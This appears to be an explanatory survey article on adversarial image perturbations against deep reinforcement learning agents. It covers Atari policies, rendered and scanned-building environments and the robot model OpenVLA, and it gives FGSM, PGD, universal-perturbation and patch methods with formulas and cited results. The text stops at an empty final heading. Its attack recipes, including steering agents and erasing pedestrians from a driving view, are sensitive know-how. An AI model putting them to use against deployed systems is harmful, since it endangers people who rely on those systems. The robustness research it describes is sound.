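# Do adversarial attacks on Atari-playing agents carry over to agents trained on realistic images?

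## What does it mean to attack an agent through its pixels?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training then adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Many agents work almost entirely from images, such as a video game screen, the view through a windscreen, or the feed from a camera on a robot's arm. An adversarial attack on such an agent is a deliberate change to its images, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes it act badly.

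The first demonstrations, in 2017, attacked agents that played Atari games, whose screens mostly show a few flat-coloured shapes on a plain background. The question of whether agents trained on more realistic images have the same weakness can mean several things, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how an attack works.

### A game of Pong

In Pong, the agent moves the right-hand paddle and the computer moves the left. Farama Foundation's *Pong*, the documentation page for the research version of the game, lists six actions (do nothing, fire, right, left, and right or left with fire) and describes the screen as a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels with values from 0 to 255. This image is the agent's observation, and the policy is the trained function that turns observations into actions. The agent gets a reward of +1 when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and −1 when it passes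 the agent's own. An episode is one game, played until one side has 21 points, and the return is the total reward over the episode.

A Pong return lies between −21 and 21. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, and reported that it averaged 20 in Pong. An expert human scored −3 and random button-pressing scored −20.4. An attack that made the DQN play no better than random would therefore lower its average return by about 40 points.

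Before passing a frame to the network, Mnih and colleagues converted it to greyscale, shrank it, and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels. They then stacked the last four frames, because a single Pong frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. This gives the network 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, which later work usually rescales to between 0 and 1. In most games the agent chooses an action every fourth frame and repeats it in between, so at 60 frames a second it makes 15 decisions a second.

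The network is small even for its time, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as simpler than most networks in supervised learning. It has two convolutional layers, which slide 16 and then 32 small filters across the image, followed by a layer of 256 units and one output per action. With six actions, it has roughly 680,000 adjustable parameters. Each output estimates the future reward from taking one action (a "Q-value"), and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

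### Perturbations and budgets

An attacker adds a change η to the network's input x, so the policy receives x + η. The attack does not alter the game itself. Researchers limit the size of η because anyone can defeat an agent by blacking out its screen. Most often, they require that no single pixel value change by more than a set amount ε. This is written ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change at any one position.

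On a scale of 0 to 1, one grey level of an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. The scale needs checking every time, because a reader who confuses 0 to 1 with 0 to 255 will misjudge an attack's size by a factor of 255. Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing*, a standard implementation of the steps above, leaves rescaling off by default. Budgets well under one grey level are also a little odd physically. Saving the frame as a normal image file would round such a perturbation away, so the attacker has to write directly into the network's input, after the camera or game emulator has produced the frame.

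How does the attacker choose η? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the recipe that most later work starts from, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's parameters and y is the answer that counts as correct. J is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from y. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one slope per pixel, which is how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. The attack raises J by changing x while θ stays fixed, whereas training lowers J by changing θ.

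A toy example is a policy that takes three pixels as input, computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃, and moves the paddle up if the score is positive and down otherwise. For the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), the score is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, so the paddle goes up. If up is the right move, the loss rises as the score falls, so the attack darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second, giving the signs (−1, +1, −1). With ε = 0.02, about five grey levels, the image becomes (0.48, 0.42, 0.28) and the score becomes 0.96 − 1.26 + 0.28 = −0.02, so the paddle goes down.

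Each pixel moved by 0.02, but the score moved by 0.02 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.12 because all three changes pushed it in the same direction. Random noise of the same size would flip this decision only if all three signs lined up, which happens one time in eight. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that in a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, changing each input by ε can shift the score by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even if ε stays the same. Random noise across 28,224 inputs mostly cancels out, so it shifts the score far less than a coordinated change of the same size.

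They then argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, but that explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM often works anyway, but the slopes it uses are accurate only close to the starting image, which is a good reason to take several small steps instead of one large one.

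Projected gradient descent (PGD) does exactly that. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The attacker takes an FGSM step of a smaller size α, then applies Π, which moves any pixel that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. The attacker then recomputes the slopes at the new image and repeats. On the three-pixel policy, PGD ends up where FGSM did, since the slopes of a linear function keep their signs. On a real network, it usually finds a more damaging image. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They took this as a sign that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but they tested classifiers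 of small images, not agents.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, while PGD needs tens to hundreds. The extra time hardly matters in a simulator, which can be paused while the attack is computed, but it does matter with a robot that keeps moving. Both methods remain in routine use. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), for example, builds a benchmark for simulated control agents around FGSM, PGD and an ℓ∞ budget.

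### Attacking a policy that has no answer key

The formula requires a y, which in image classification is the image's label, such as "cat". Pong frames don't come labelled with the correct move, so *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) uses the agent's most probable action as the label. If the policy gives that action probability p, the loss is −log p, and raising the loss makes the policy less likely to choose it.

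DQN needs one more adjustment. It always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and a tiny change to the image almost never changes which action that is, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and FGSM can't use it. Huang and colleagues therefore used a softmax to turn the Q-values into probabilities. For instance, Q-values of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.4 become about 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, and the loss is −log 0.44, or 0.82. They used the softmax only to compute the perturbation, and the agent still took the action with the highest Q-value.

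The trick assumes that the agent plays well, since pushing a bad player off its first choice does little harm. It also steers the policy away from the best action but not towards the worst, so the agent may only switch from an action with a Q-value of 1.2 to one with a Q-value of 1.0, which barely reduces the expected return. Policies that output continuous motor commands don't choose from a list of actions, so attackers instead maximise some distance between the outputs on the clean and the altered image.

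### Other ways to alter the image

FGSM and PGD as described compute a new perturbation for every frame. A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern added to every frame. The attacker computes this pattern beforehand and needs no gradients while the agent is running. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) introduced the idea and demonstrated one small pattern that made a classifier mislabel most natural images.

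An adversarial patch can change pixels by any amount, but only within a limited area. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) presented patches that an attacker can print, place in a scene and photograph, without knowing the lighting or camera angle in advance. For a moving agent, a patch stuck on a wall is very different from one pasted into the same corner of every image, because the patch on the wall grows, shrinks and tilts in its view as it moves. *AdvScene* (2026) measures a patch's effectiveness across distances and viewpoints, not as a single number.

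Semantic attacks change what the image depicts. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car approaching a pedestrian on a crossing. Their attack uses an image generator to erase the pedestrian from the camera view, and the car drives on. PGD with a budget of 15/255 covered the same kind of scene in visible noise but did not remove the pedestrians.

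If noise in the picture makes an agent drive on when a person would still brake, something is wrong with the agent. A semantic attack changes what the picture shows, for example by removing the pedestrian, so a person would drive on too. Even a flawless policy fails against a good enough semantic attack, because the information it needs is gone. The two kinds of attack can be hard to tell apart in very simple images. When Huang and colleagues limited the total change to a Pong frame (an ℓ1 budget) instead of the change per pixel, FGSM added a fake ball below the real one.

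Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim network's parameters and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and has two main options. The first is to estimate the gradients by querying the policy repeatedly, which takes hundreds or thousands of queries per perturbation, by Schott and colleagues' figures. The second is to train a substitute policy on the same task and attack that, hoping the perturbation also works on the victim. White-box tests are well suited to finding out whether a weakness exists, but they don't reliably show how easily an outsider could exploit it.

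### One mistake among many decisions

An attack on an image classifier succeeds as soon as the photograph is misclassified, but the harm from an agent's wrong move depends on when it happens. In Pong, a wrong move leaves the paddle slightly out of place, and the agent makes another decision a fifteenth of a second later. If the ball is at the far end of the court, the agent has time to recover, but if the ball is about to arrive, the same mistake loses a point. A perturbation that leaves the action unchanged does no harm, however much it changes the network's internal numbers.

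Errors can also build on each other, since a wrong action changes what the agent observes next and may lead it into situations it rarely met in training. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured this on a simulated robot arm by removing an adversarial patch partway through a task and letting the policy continue with clean images. When the patch stayed for one more block of actions (0.4 seconds) after it began to affect the robot, 70.7% of episodes still succeeded. When it stayed for five blocks (two seconds), only 36.2% did. As a control, they injected random action errors of the same size over five blocks, and 89.9% of those episodes recovered. The patch did more damage than random errors of the same size because it led the arm into positions that were hard to get out of.

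The share of frames on which an attack changes the agent's action is a weak substitute for the loss of return or the drop in success rate. FGSM with the preferred action as its label is designed to change the action on the current frame, not to lower the score. An attack that plans ahead could do more damage with fewer altered frames, so a failed frame-by-frame attack is only limited evidence that an agent is safe. Zhang and colleagues also found that early or frequent perturbations were especially harmful to their control agents.

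### Three meanings of "carry over"

If an attack beats a Pong agent, saying that it carries over to an agent that navigates a scanned building could mean at least three things.

The weakest claim is that some small or contrived change to the image makes the navigation agent fail too. Any successful attack is evidence for this, including one that nobody has tried on Atari. *Consistent Attack* (2022) supports the claim by reporting universal perturbations that cut the performance of agents in scanned buildings.

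A more specific claim is that the same attack method works. The attacker uses the same method, such as PGD with the same kind of loss, but computes a new perturbation from the new network's gradients. Testing this properly means running one method on both kinds of agent, as Sun and colleagues did with Atari games, the 3D shooter Doom and a driving simulator.

The strongest claim is that a perturbation computed against one agent also defeats the other. Huang and colleagues found this kind of transfer between policies trained separately on the same Atari game. Transfer from Pong to an agent trained on realistic images of a building would be much more surprising. A Pong perturbation is an 84 by 84 by 4 array of greyscale values, which has to be resized before it fits a colour camera image.

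Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, except that any successful attack shows the agent is vulnerable to something. If a Pong pattern has no effect on a robot, the robot isn't necessarily robust, because an attack computed for it might succeed. Similarly, FGSM may fail on a network that PGD would break. Even when one method succeeds on both kinds of agent, we need comparable budgets and measures of harm to tell whether they are equally fragile.

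## What did the experiments on Atari agents show?

In early 2017, Huang and colleagues attacked agents playing Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command. For each game, they trained agents with DQN, TRPO (trust region policy optimization) and A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). DQN trains a network to output Q-values, while TRPO and A3C train a network to output a probability for each action. All the agents used the same small network architecture as the original DQN, so any difference in robustness came from how they learned.

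Because two runs of the same algorithm can produce rather different policies, Huang and colleagues trained five policies for each game and algorithm, starting from different random weights, and kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best. Sometimes only one met that threshold, as with A3C on Seaquest. They then perturbed the input with FGSM at every step and averaged the return over ten episodes.

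The attack worked on every game and algorithm tested. With ε = 0.001, a change of about a quarter of one grey level, it often cut the return by half or more. The DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

The experiments also included attacks that limited the total change to the input, known as an ℓ1 limit. Changing all 28,224 input values by 0.001 adds up to a total change of about 28. Under an ℓ1 limit, the attacker can put that total wherever it does the most harm, for example by turning 28 values from black to white and leaving the rest alone. For a given ε, this attack did the most damage. It is also much easier to see, because it can produce 28 white dots, whereas changing every value by 0.001 shifts each one by an invisible quarter of a grey level.

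These results are plotted as curves, so the table gives exact figures from a more recent rerun. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran FGSM on Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They added a fourth algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), a simpler relative of TRPO. The scores are averages over ten runs.

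| Agent | No attack | White-box FGSM | Black-box FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 355.8 | 34.3 | 118.3 |
| A3C | 384.5 | 35.5 | 120.4 |
| TRPO | 415.6 | 34.6 | 128.2 |
| PPO | 426.6 | 40.6 | 130.3 |

He et al. found that all four agents lost around 90% of their score to the white-box attack, and DQN did no worse than the rest. They limited the perturbation's ℓ2 norm (its Euclidean length) and used a different game, so this result doesn't refute the earlier ranking, but it suggests that DQN isn't always more fragile than other agents.

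### Transfer between agents

In the black-box column, the attacker has to compute the perturbation on a substitute policy, and the agents still lost about two thirds of their score. Huang and colleagues, who had found the same pattern nine years earlier, distinguished two cases. In one, the attacker trains a substitute with the victim's algorithm, so only the random starting weights differ. In the other, the attacker doesn't know the algorithm and uses a different one, for instance attacking a DQN agent with perturbations computed on an A3C agent.

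Both kinds of transfer worked but did less damage than a white-box attack. Transfer between algorithms was weaker, though it still lowered the return significantly in most games, particularly at larger budgets. Perturbations with an ℓ1 budget transferred best, and in most cases they did nearly as much harm across algorithms as on the network they came from. A plausible reason is that a few bright dots change what the screen appears to show (like the fake ball in Pong), and any agent that plays the game has to react to that.

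In all of these tests, the substitute had learned the same game as the victim, so the results don't show whether a perturbation made for Pong would have any effect in Seaquest.

Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much the attacker needs to know. Training a substitute agent requires access to the game, but their attacker can't play it and can only eavesdrop on the victim and alter the images it receives. They had in mind something like a vehicle that sends its camera feed to a server over a wireless network and receives commands on a separate channel, which the attacker may or may not be able to read.

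What the attacker can overhear determines which stand-in model they can train:

- An attacker who sees only the frames trains a model to predict the next frame.
- One who also sees the rewards can train a model to estimate how much reward will follow from the current frame.
- One who sees the frames and the actions can train a model to imitate the agent.

The attacker then runs FGSM on the stand-in and feeds the perturbed frames to the real agent. A frame predictor helps because it comes to rely on some of the same parts of the picture as the agent. To predict the next frame of Breakout, it has to work out where the paddle will go, which depends on what the agent is about to do.

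Inkawhich and colleagues tested this on DQN and PPO agents in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. The imitator did about as much damage as a full substitute agent in all four games. The reward estimator generally needed a larger budget to match it. The frame predictor was usually weaker too, except in Breakout, where it roughly matched the imitator. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to Breakout being fully predictable from one frame to the next, whereas Pong has an opponent whose paddle the agent doesn't control.

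PGD, which takes several steps, did no better here than single-step FGSM. The researchers' explanation is that the extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to peculiarities of the stand-in that the victim doesn't share. So PGD's usual advantage over FGSM can disappear when the attacker lacks the victim's gradients.

### Is it just noise?

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, tested whether random disturbances would ruin an A3C agent's play on Pong, using frames shrunk to 42 by 42 pixels. They brightened each pixel by a random amount between 0 and a maximum β. The agent played nearly as well as before with β at 0.02 or below, but its performance fell severely at 0.05 and above. FGSM, which they tested at 0.001 and 0.005, succeeded with much smaller changes. The direction of the change clearly matters a great deal, but the agent also wasn't robust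 to mild random brightening.

Inkawhich and colleagues also found that small random noise hurt their agents significantly. They blamed the narrow training data, since Atari frames never contain the noise or changes in lighting that photographs do. This meant that a perturbation made using a bad stand-in might work only because it was noise. They therefore trained all the victim agents with random noise added to the frames, and the attacks still succeeded.

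Kos and Song also mapped the agent's actions around a single frame. They moved the image by small amounts along the FGSM direction and along a random direction perpendicular to it, and recorded the action at each point. The map was a patchwork of small regions with different actions. Some of Pong's six actions do the same thing, but the patchwork remained after Kos and Song merged the duplicates. This is one frame from one agent, so it's more an illustration than a measurement, but it fits with how small a change to the image can change the agent's action.

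### Attacking fewer frames

Kos and Song tested several ways to reduce the attacker's work, all with ε = 0.001. Perturbing only every tenth frame, about 125 frames per episode, did little harm. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine in between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. This is striking because FGSM tailors each perturbation to one image, yet the perturbations kept working after the ball had moved.

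Kos and Song also tested an attack that uses the agent's value function to choose which frames to perturb. An A3C agent learns this function alongside its policy, and it estimates the reward still to come from the current frame. In Pong, the estimate rises when the agent is about to win a point. Kos and Song perturbed a frame only when the estimate exceeded 1.4, which happened about 120 times per episode. This was much more effective than perturbing every tenth frame, which altered almost the same number of frames.

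In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) let the attacker change only a few pixels in a few frames, without access to the network's weights. The attacker could show the policy an image and read the probability of each action, which is less access than a white-box attacker has but more than an outsider watching the agent play would get.

To choose the pixels, they used a genetic algorithm. It starts with ten random candidates, each a list of pixel positions and new brightness values. For each candidate it queries the policy and computes

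D = (highest probability of any other action) − (probability of the original action)

If D is positive, the agent's move has changed and the search stops. Otherwise the algorithm keeps the best candidates, recombines and mutates them, and tries again, for up to 400 queries per frame. The attack chooses frames by measuring how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. It concentrates on frames where one action is much more probable than the others, because the choice of action probably matters there, as when a ball is about to reach the paddle.

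The experiments covered six games (Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and Beam Rider) and agents trained by four algorithms. In most games, changing four pixels removed almost all of the return. On Qbert, changing two pixels cut the DQN agent's score from 10,000 points to 0. On Breakout, changing a single pixel out of 7,056 cut every agent's score by more than half.

In the most extreme result, the Breakout DQN agent's score fell from 224 to 13.7 when the attacker altered one pixel in about six frames per episode, out of an average of 535. The PPO agent's score also fell sharply when the attacker altered 27 frames.

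Breakout is an unusually good target for adversarial attacks. The player has five lives and loses one with each missed ball, so a few badly timed errors end the game, and the agent loses all the points it would have scored later. The ball is also only a pixel or two across in an 84 by 84 frame, so one bright pixel can look a lot like a second ball. Some one-pixel attacks may therefore be closer to semantic attacks than to noise.

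### One pattern for every frame

The reused perturbations on Pong lasted for ten frames. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, built universal perturbations that last for the whole game and work in later games too. They attacked DQN, PPO and A2C agents (A2C is a close relative of A3C) on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a busy road. Their method is white-box, and all the heavy computation happens beforehand:

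1. The attacker copies the victim's network and records everything the victim sees during one episode.
2. The attacker discards the inputs where the choice of action hardly matters. For each recorded input, they convert the Q-values to probabilities with a softmax and compute the variance across actions. They keep the input if its variance is at least the average for the episode.
3. Starting from a blank pattern r, the attacker goes through the remaining inputs one at a time. If adding r already changes the action, they move on. If not, they find the smallest extra change Δr that would change it, and add that to r.
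4. After each addition, they clip r so that no pixel exceeds the budget ε.
5. They repeat the whole pass until r changes the action on 95% of the inputs they kept, or until they reach a set number of passes.

Step 3 relies on an existing method called DeepFool. It treats the network as linear near the current image and heads for the closest point where another action would take over. If m is the current action and l is the nearest rival, the step is

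Δr = ( |Q(s, l) − Q(s, m)| / ‖w‖² ) · w, where w = ∇Q(s, l) − ∇Q(s, m)

The three-pixel policy from the previous section had a score of 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ = 0.1, and the paddle goes down once the score is no longer positive. The squared length of the weights is 4 + 9 + 1 = 14, so the smallest change that brings the score to zero is 0.1/14 times (−2, +3, −1), or about (−0.014, +0.021, −0.007). DeepFool moves the more influential pixels further, whereas FGSM moved every pixel by the same amount. On a real network, DeepFool has to repeat the step a few times because the linear approximation isn't exact.

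The attack has two versions. UAP-S uses a different pattern for each of the four stacked frames. UAP-O uses the same pattern for all four, so the attacker can add it to each new frame as it arrives.

Ordinary FGSM, recomputed for each input, was still the most effective attack overall, and UAP-S usually came second. When ε was at least 0.004 (about one grey level), UAP-S cut the return by over 50% in all nine combinations of game and algorithm. At ε = 0.01, every attack tested almost completely destroyed the agent's performance, except against the PPO agent on Freeway. Random noise of the same size caused no significant drop. The DQN agent on Pong went from winning every game 21–0 to losing every game 0–21 under UAP-S, and its average return under UAP-O was −19.8. On Freeway, the DQN agent's score fell from 34 to 2.1 with UAP-S and to 4.0 with UAP-O.

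Speed was the main reason for building these attacks. At 60 frames a second, an attacker who doesn't want to pause the game has about 16 milliseconds per frame. For the DQN agent on Pong, computing the pattern in advance took 36 seconds with UAP-S and 138 seconds with UAP-O, but adding it to a frame took only 0.027 milliseconds. An earlier attack that computed one pattern from the opening frames of each episode needed 5.3 seconds in the middle of the game, which is far too long.

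FGSM took 1.3 milliseconds, so it was also fast enough, but it is hard to apply to a stack of frames. It perturbs all four frames, and the agent already holds three of them in memory from earlier steps. The attacker would have to rewrite those three in the agent's memory at every step. A pattern prepared in advance avoids this, which matters more than saving a millisecond.

### Steering an agent

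Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, had already objected to rewriting the frames stored in the agent's memory, so they perturbed only the newest frame. They attacked DQN and Rainbow (a DQN with several later improvements) on Space Invaders, Pong, Air Raid and HERO. Perturbations limited to 0.1 on the 0–255 scale, or 0.0004 on the scale used here, cut Rainbow's return on Space Invaders by more than half. The attack therefore works without access to the agent's memory, although that access makes it simpler to compute.

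Hussenot and colleagues had more mixed results with fixed patterns. On Space Invaders, one constant pattern with an ℓ2 budget brought Rainbow down to the level of random play, but constant patterns with an ℓ∞ budget were ineffective. Tekgul and colleagues, by contrast, reported near-total losses from fixed ℓ∞ patterns. The method may be one reason, since Hussenot and colleagues averaged gradients over an episode instead of using a DeepFool search. But a similar averaging attack by Tekgul and colleagues also made the DQN agent lose 21–0 at Pong, although on photographs it did much worse than the search. The agents and games differed too, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences. Fixed patterns evidently don't work equally well on every Atari agent.

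Hussenot and colleagues also tried to make the agent take specific actions, rather than just play badly. For each action, they computed one fixed mask that pushes DQN towards that action. As DQN played, a Rainbow agent received the same frames and picked a move, and the attacker added the matching mask to DQN's next frame. DQN made Rainbow's move more than 95% of the time. Since Rainbow is the better player, the attack raised DQN's score. The attack did not strictly limit how much a mask could change the image, and one mask changed some pixels by as much as 75 grey levels out of 255, though only in small areas.

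Perturbations computed separately for each frame could steer even an untrained DQN. Its weights were random, but it reached Rainbow's score with a budget of 5 grey levels on Space Invaders and 10 on HERO. The network had not learned anything about either game, so all of the skill came from the perturbations.

### A newer agent on the same game

Most of the agents discussed so far turn a short stack of frames directly into an action. DreamerV3, a world-model agent, instead acts on an internal summary of what it has seen, which it updates with each frame. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3 on Pong, with 64 by 64 colour frames and a budget of 24/255, or about 0.094. This was nine times the budget at which universal perturbations had severely reduced the older Pong agents' returns, but the same kind of perturbation only lowered DreamerV3's return from 21 to 18.

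Their own attack lowered it to 3. The attack first computes perturbations for 600 frames, each chosen to reduce the agent's estimate of its future reward, and extracts the 32 patterns that best summarise them. During the game, it searches only for the most harmful mixture of those patterns. It changes the mixture smoothly from frame to frame so that the effect builds up in the agent's internal summary.

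Wang and colleagues ran only five episodes per attack and started each attack at step 200, after the agent had time to score, so their returns aren't directly comparable with the −21 of the older agents. Still, the gap between returns of 18 and 3 shows how misleading a single failed attack can be. Since the game is still Pong, realistic images can't explain why DreamerV3 was harder to attack.

Attacks on Atari agents have improved. He et al. trained a network to generate each perturbation from the history of frames, actions and earlier perturbations, and its attacks brought the scores of all four Breakout agents below 9 points. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Korkmaz that even agents trained to resist attacks remain vulnerable to some perturbations.

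### What the agents and attackers had in common

Tekgul and colleagues noted that episodes of the same Atari game don't differ much, which is why an attacker can learn so much from recording just one. Hussenot and colleagues made the games less predictable for the agent with "sticky actions", a setting in which the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action whatever the agent chooses, and their attacks still worked. Even with sticky actions, the next game of Pong has the same court, colours and opponent.

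The networks in the 2017–2021 experiments were small, and most followed DQN's design closely. This similarity probably helped perturbations transfer, since the substitute and the victim often had the same architecture as well as the same training images. Because both the images and the networks were simple, we can't determine from these experiments which of them made the agents vulnerable.

Every attacker, even the eavesdropper who knew nothing about the agent's goals, could directly change any pixel of any frame the agent received. Nobody in the experiments placed anything in the game's world or sent a perturbation through a camera, although Huang and colleagues suggested that paint on a road might confuse a self-driving car in a similar way, and Qu and colleagues imagined a sticker on a stop sign.

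## Which benchmarks have more realistic images, and can their results be compared?

"Realistic" images can be either rendered or filmed. A game engine can draw an imaginary street with convincing shadows and reflections. A camera pointed at a real street also records sensor noise, glare, blur and litter that an artist might not think to add. Both kinds of image contain far more detail than a Pong screen, but an attack that works on rendered images won't necessarily work on filmed ones.

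The table below lists the main environments from least to most realistic, though the order is partly a matter of judgement. The scores are for agents that are not under attack. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured the Procgen scores in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, and Sun and colleagues measured those for Doom and AirSim. The Habitat scores come from *Consistent Attack*. The LIBERO range comes from Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), who attacked OpenVLA in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model (VLA), meaning a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. It takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands.

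| Environment | What the agent sees | Input size | Task | Usual victim | Score without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen | Cartoon 2D games | 64 × 64, colour | Collect fruit, reach a coin | PPO | FruitBot 30.2, CoinRun 8.3, Jumper 8.7 |
| ViZDoom | First-person view in the shooter Doom | 320 × 240 colour, often shrunk to 84 × 84 grey | Fight monsters | DQN | 75.4 |
| TORCS | Simple 3D racetracks | Chosen by the researcher | Drive fast without leaving the track | Agents with Atari-style networks | Reward for speed along the track |
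| LIBERO | Rendered tabletops and robot arm | About 224 × 224, colour | Move objects as instructed | OpenVLA | 54% to 88% success |
| CARLA | Rendered city streets | Chosen by the researcher | Follow a route through traffic | Policies trained by imitation or reinforcement | Share of route completed, less penalties |
| AirSim | Rendered city streets | Often shrunk to 84 × 84 grey | Drive through traffic | DQN | 40.3 |
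| Habitat | Scans of real buildings | 256 × 256 by default, colour or depth | Walk to a given point | PPO | Colour: 83% success (Gibson), 51% (Matterport3D) |
| BridgeData V2 | Video of real robot arms | About 224 × 224 after resizing | Grasp, place and rearrange objects | OpenVLA | None, since these are recordings |

### Rendered worlds

Procgen's images are hardly more realistic than Atari's, but a program generates new levels at random, so the agent can't memorise a fixed screen. Oikarinen and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels and tested them on those levels and on the full range. Without any attack, the Jumper agent scored 8.69 on the familiar levels and 4.22 on the full range. A PGD attack with a budget of 3/255 lowered its score on the familiar levels to 4.50, so switching to the full range reduced the score about as much as the attack did. Atari agents are usually tested on the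 same game they trained on, so their unattacked scores don't include a similar drop.

ViZDoom turns the 1993 game Doom into a research environment, with textured walls and a view that changes as the player turns. TORCS is a car-racing simulator with similarly dated graphics. CARLA and AirSim use Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine, to draw streets with buildings, traffic and changing light.

LIBERO's graphics are plainer than CARLA's, with tidy objects and even lighting. However, OpenVLA, the model under attack, was trained on photographs and real robot video before it was fine-tuned for LIBERO, so it has been trained on far more real images than the benchmark's graphics suggest. A DQN agent, by contrast, is trained only on images from its own game.

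### Scanned buildings and real video

To make a scene for Habitat, someone scans a real building with a depth-sensing camera, and software joins the images into a textured 3D model. Habitat then renders the view from the agent's position. The furniture, clutter and colours come from a real place, but the scan may have holes or smeared surfaces, and no people move through the scene. Gibson and Matterport3D (MP3D) are two widely used collections of these scans, and HM3D is a newer one with 1,000 buildings.

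Some Habitat agents receive a depth map instead of a colour image. Each value in the map is the distance to the nearest surface, so the map doesn't show wallpaper, paintings or shadows. In *Consistent Attack*, the depth agent reached its goal in 92% of Gibson episodes, compared with 83% for the colour agent. An attack on the depth agent takes place in a realistic building, but it's weak evidence about how attacks work on photographs.

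In the usual task, PointGoal, the agent is given the coordinates of a destination and up to 500 actions to get there. Researchers report the success rate and SPL (success weighted by path length). For SPL, a failed episode scores zero, and a successful one scores the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled. An agent that walks 12.5 metres to a point 10 metres away scores 0.8.

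BridgeData V2 contains 60,096 recordings of real robots in 24 environments. Because the frames are already recorded, a policy's actions can't change what happens next. Researchers can add a patch to a frame and compare the policy's motor command with the recorded one, but they can't find out whether the robot would have recovered from a wrong command.

Wang and colleagues measured this difference with a "normalised action discrepancy", the error in a motor command divided by the largest possible error. If a command can range from −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.2, the largest possible error is 1.2. An attacked policy that outputs −0.4 is off by 0.6, a discrepancy of 50%. This measure is more informative than counting changed actions, because OpenVLA divides each command's range into 256 steps, and a change of one step barely affects the robot.

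They then took the patches designed on real video and tested them in LIBERO. They also ran 100 trials, split across three tasks, on a physical arm filmed by a fixed webcam. This is the most realistic setting of all, but the number of trials per task is small.

### Realistic scenes at Atari size

Sun and colleagues converted their colour Doom frames to greyscale and shrank them from 320 × 240 to 84 × 84. This reduced the policy's input from 230,400 values per frame to 7,056, about 3% as many. They shrank the AirSim camera view to the same size and didn't stack frames in any environment.

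Using the same input size and learning algorithm makes Atari, Doom and driving easier to compare. But at this resolution a distant pedestrian may occupy only a pixel or two, and the images have no colour. The driving scene is realistic, but the network's input is still much like an Atari frame, so we can't tell from these agents' results how a policy with a full-resolution colour camera would behave.

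### Driving without pictures

Many papers on attacks against autonomous driving use no images. The policy in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) receives a list of 26 numbers, although the paper opens by describing agents that learn from high-dimensional observations. Two of the numbers are the car's own speed and heading. The other 24 give the distance, orientation, speed and direction of travel of each of the six nearest vehicles.

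*Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of observation for a left turn across traffic in SUMO, a traffic simulator. Its FGSM and PGD attacks, which researchers also use on Atari frames, cause frequent collisions. But a perturbation here might make a car 20 metres away appear to be 19 metres away, so the collisions don't show whether a camera-based policy would misread a slightly altered picture of that car.

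A paper's title and abstract often don't show whether the agent receives images. The definition of the state or observation space does, usually under a heading such as "Markov decision process" or "environment setting". This is also worth checking for robots, since many simulated control tasks provide joint positions and velocities instead of camera views. Oikarinen and colleagues include such tasks alongside their image-based games.

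### Robot robustness suites

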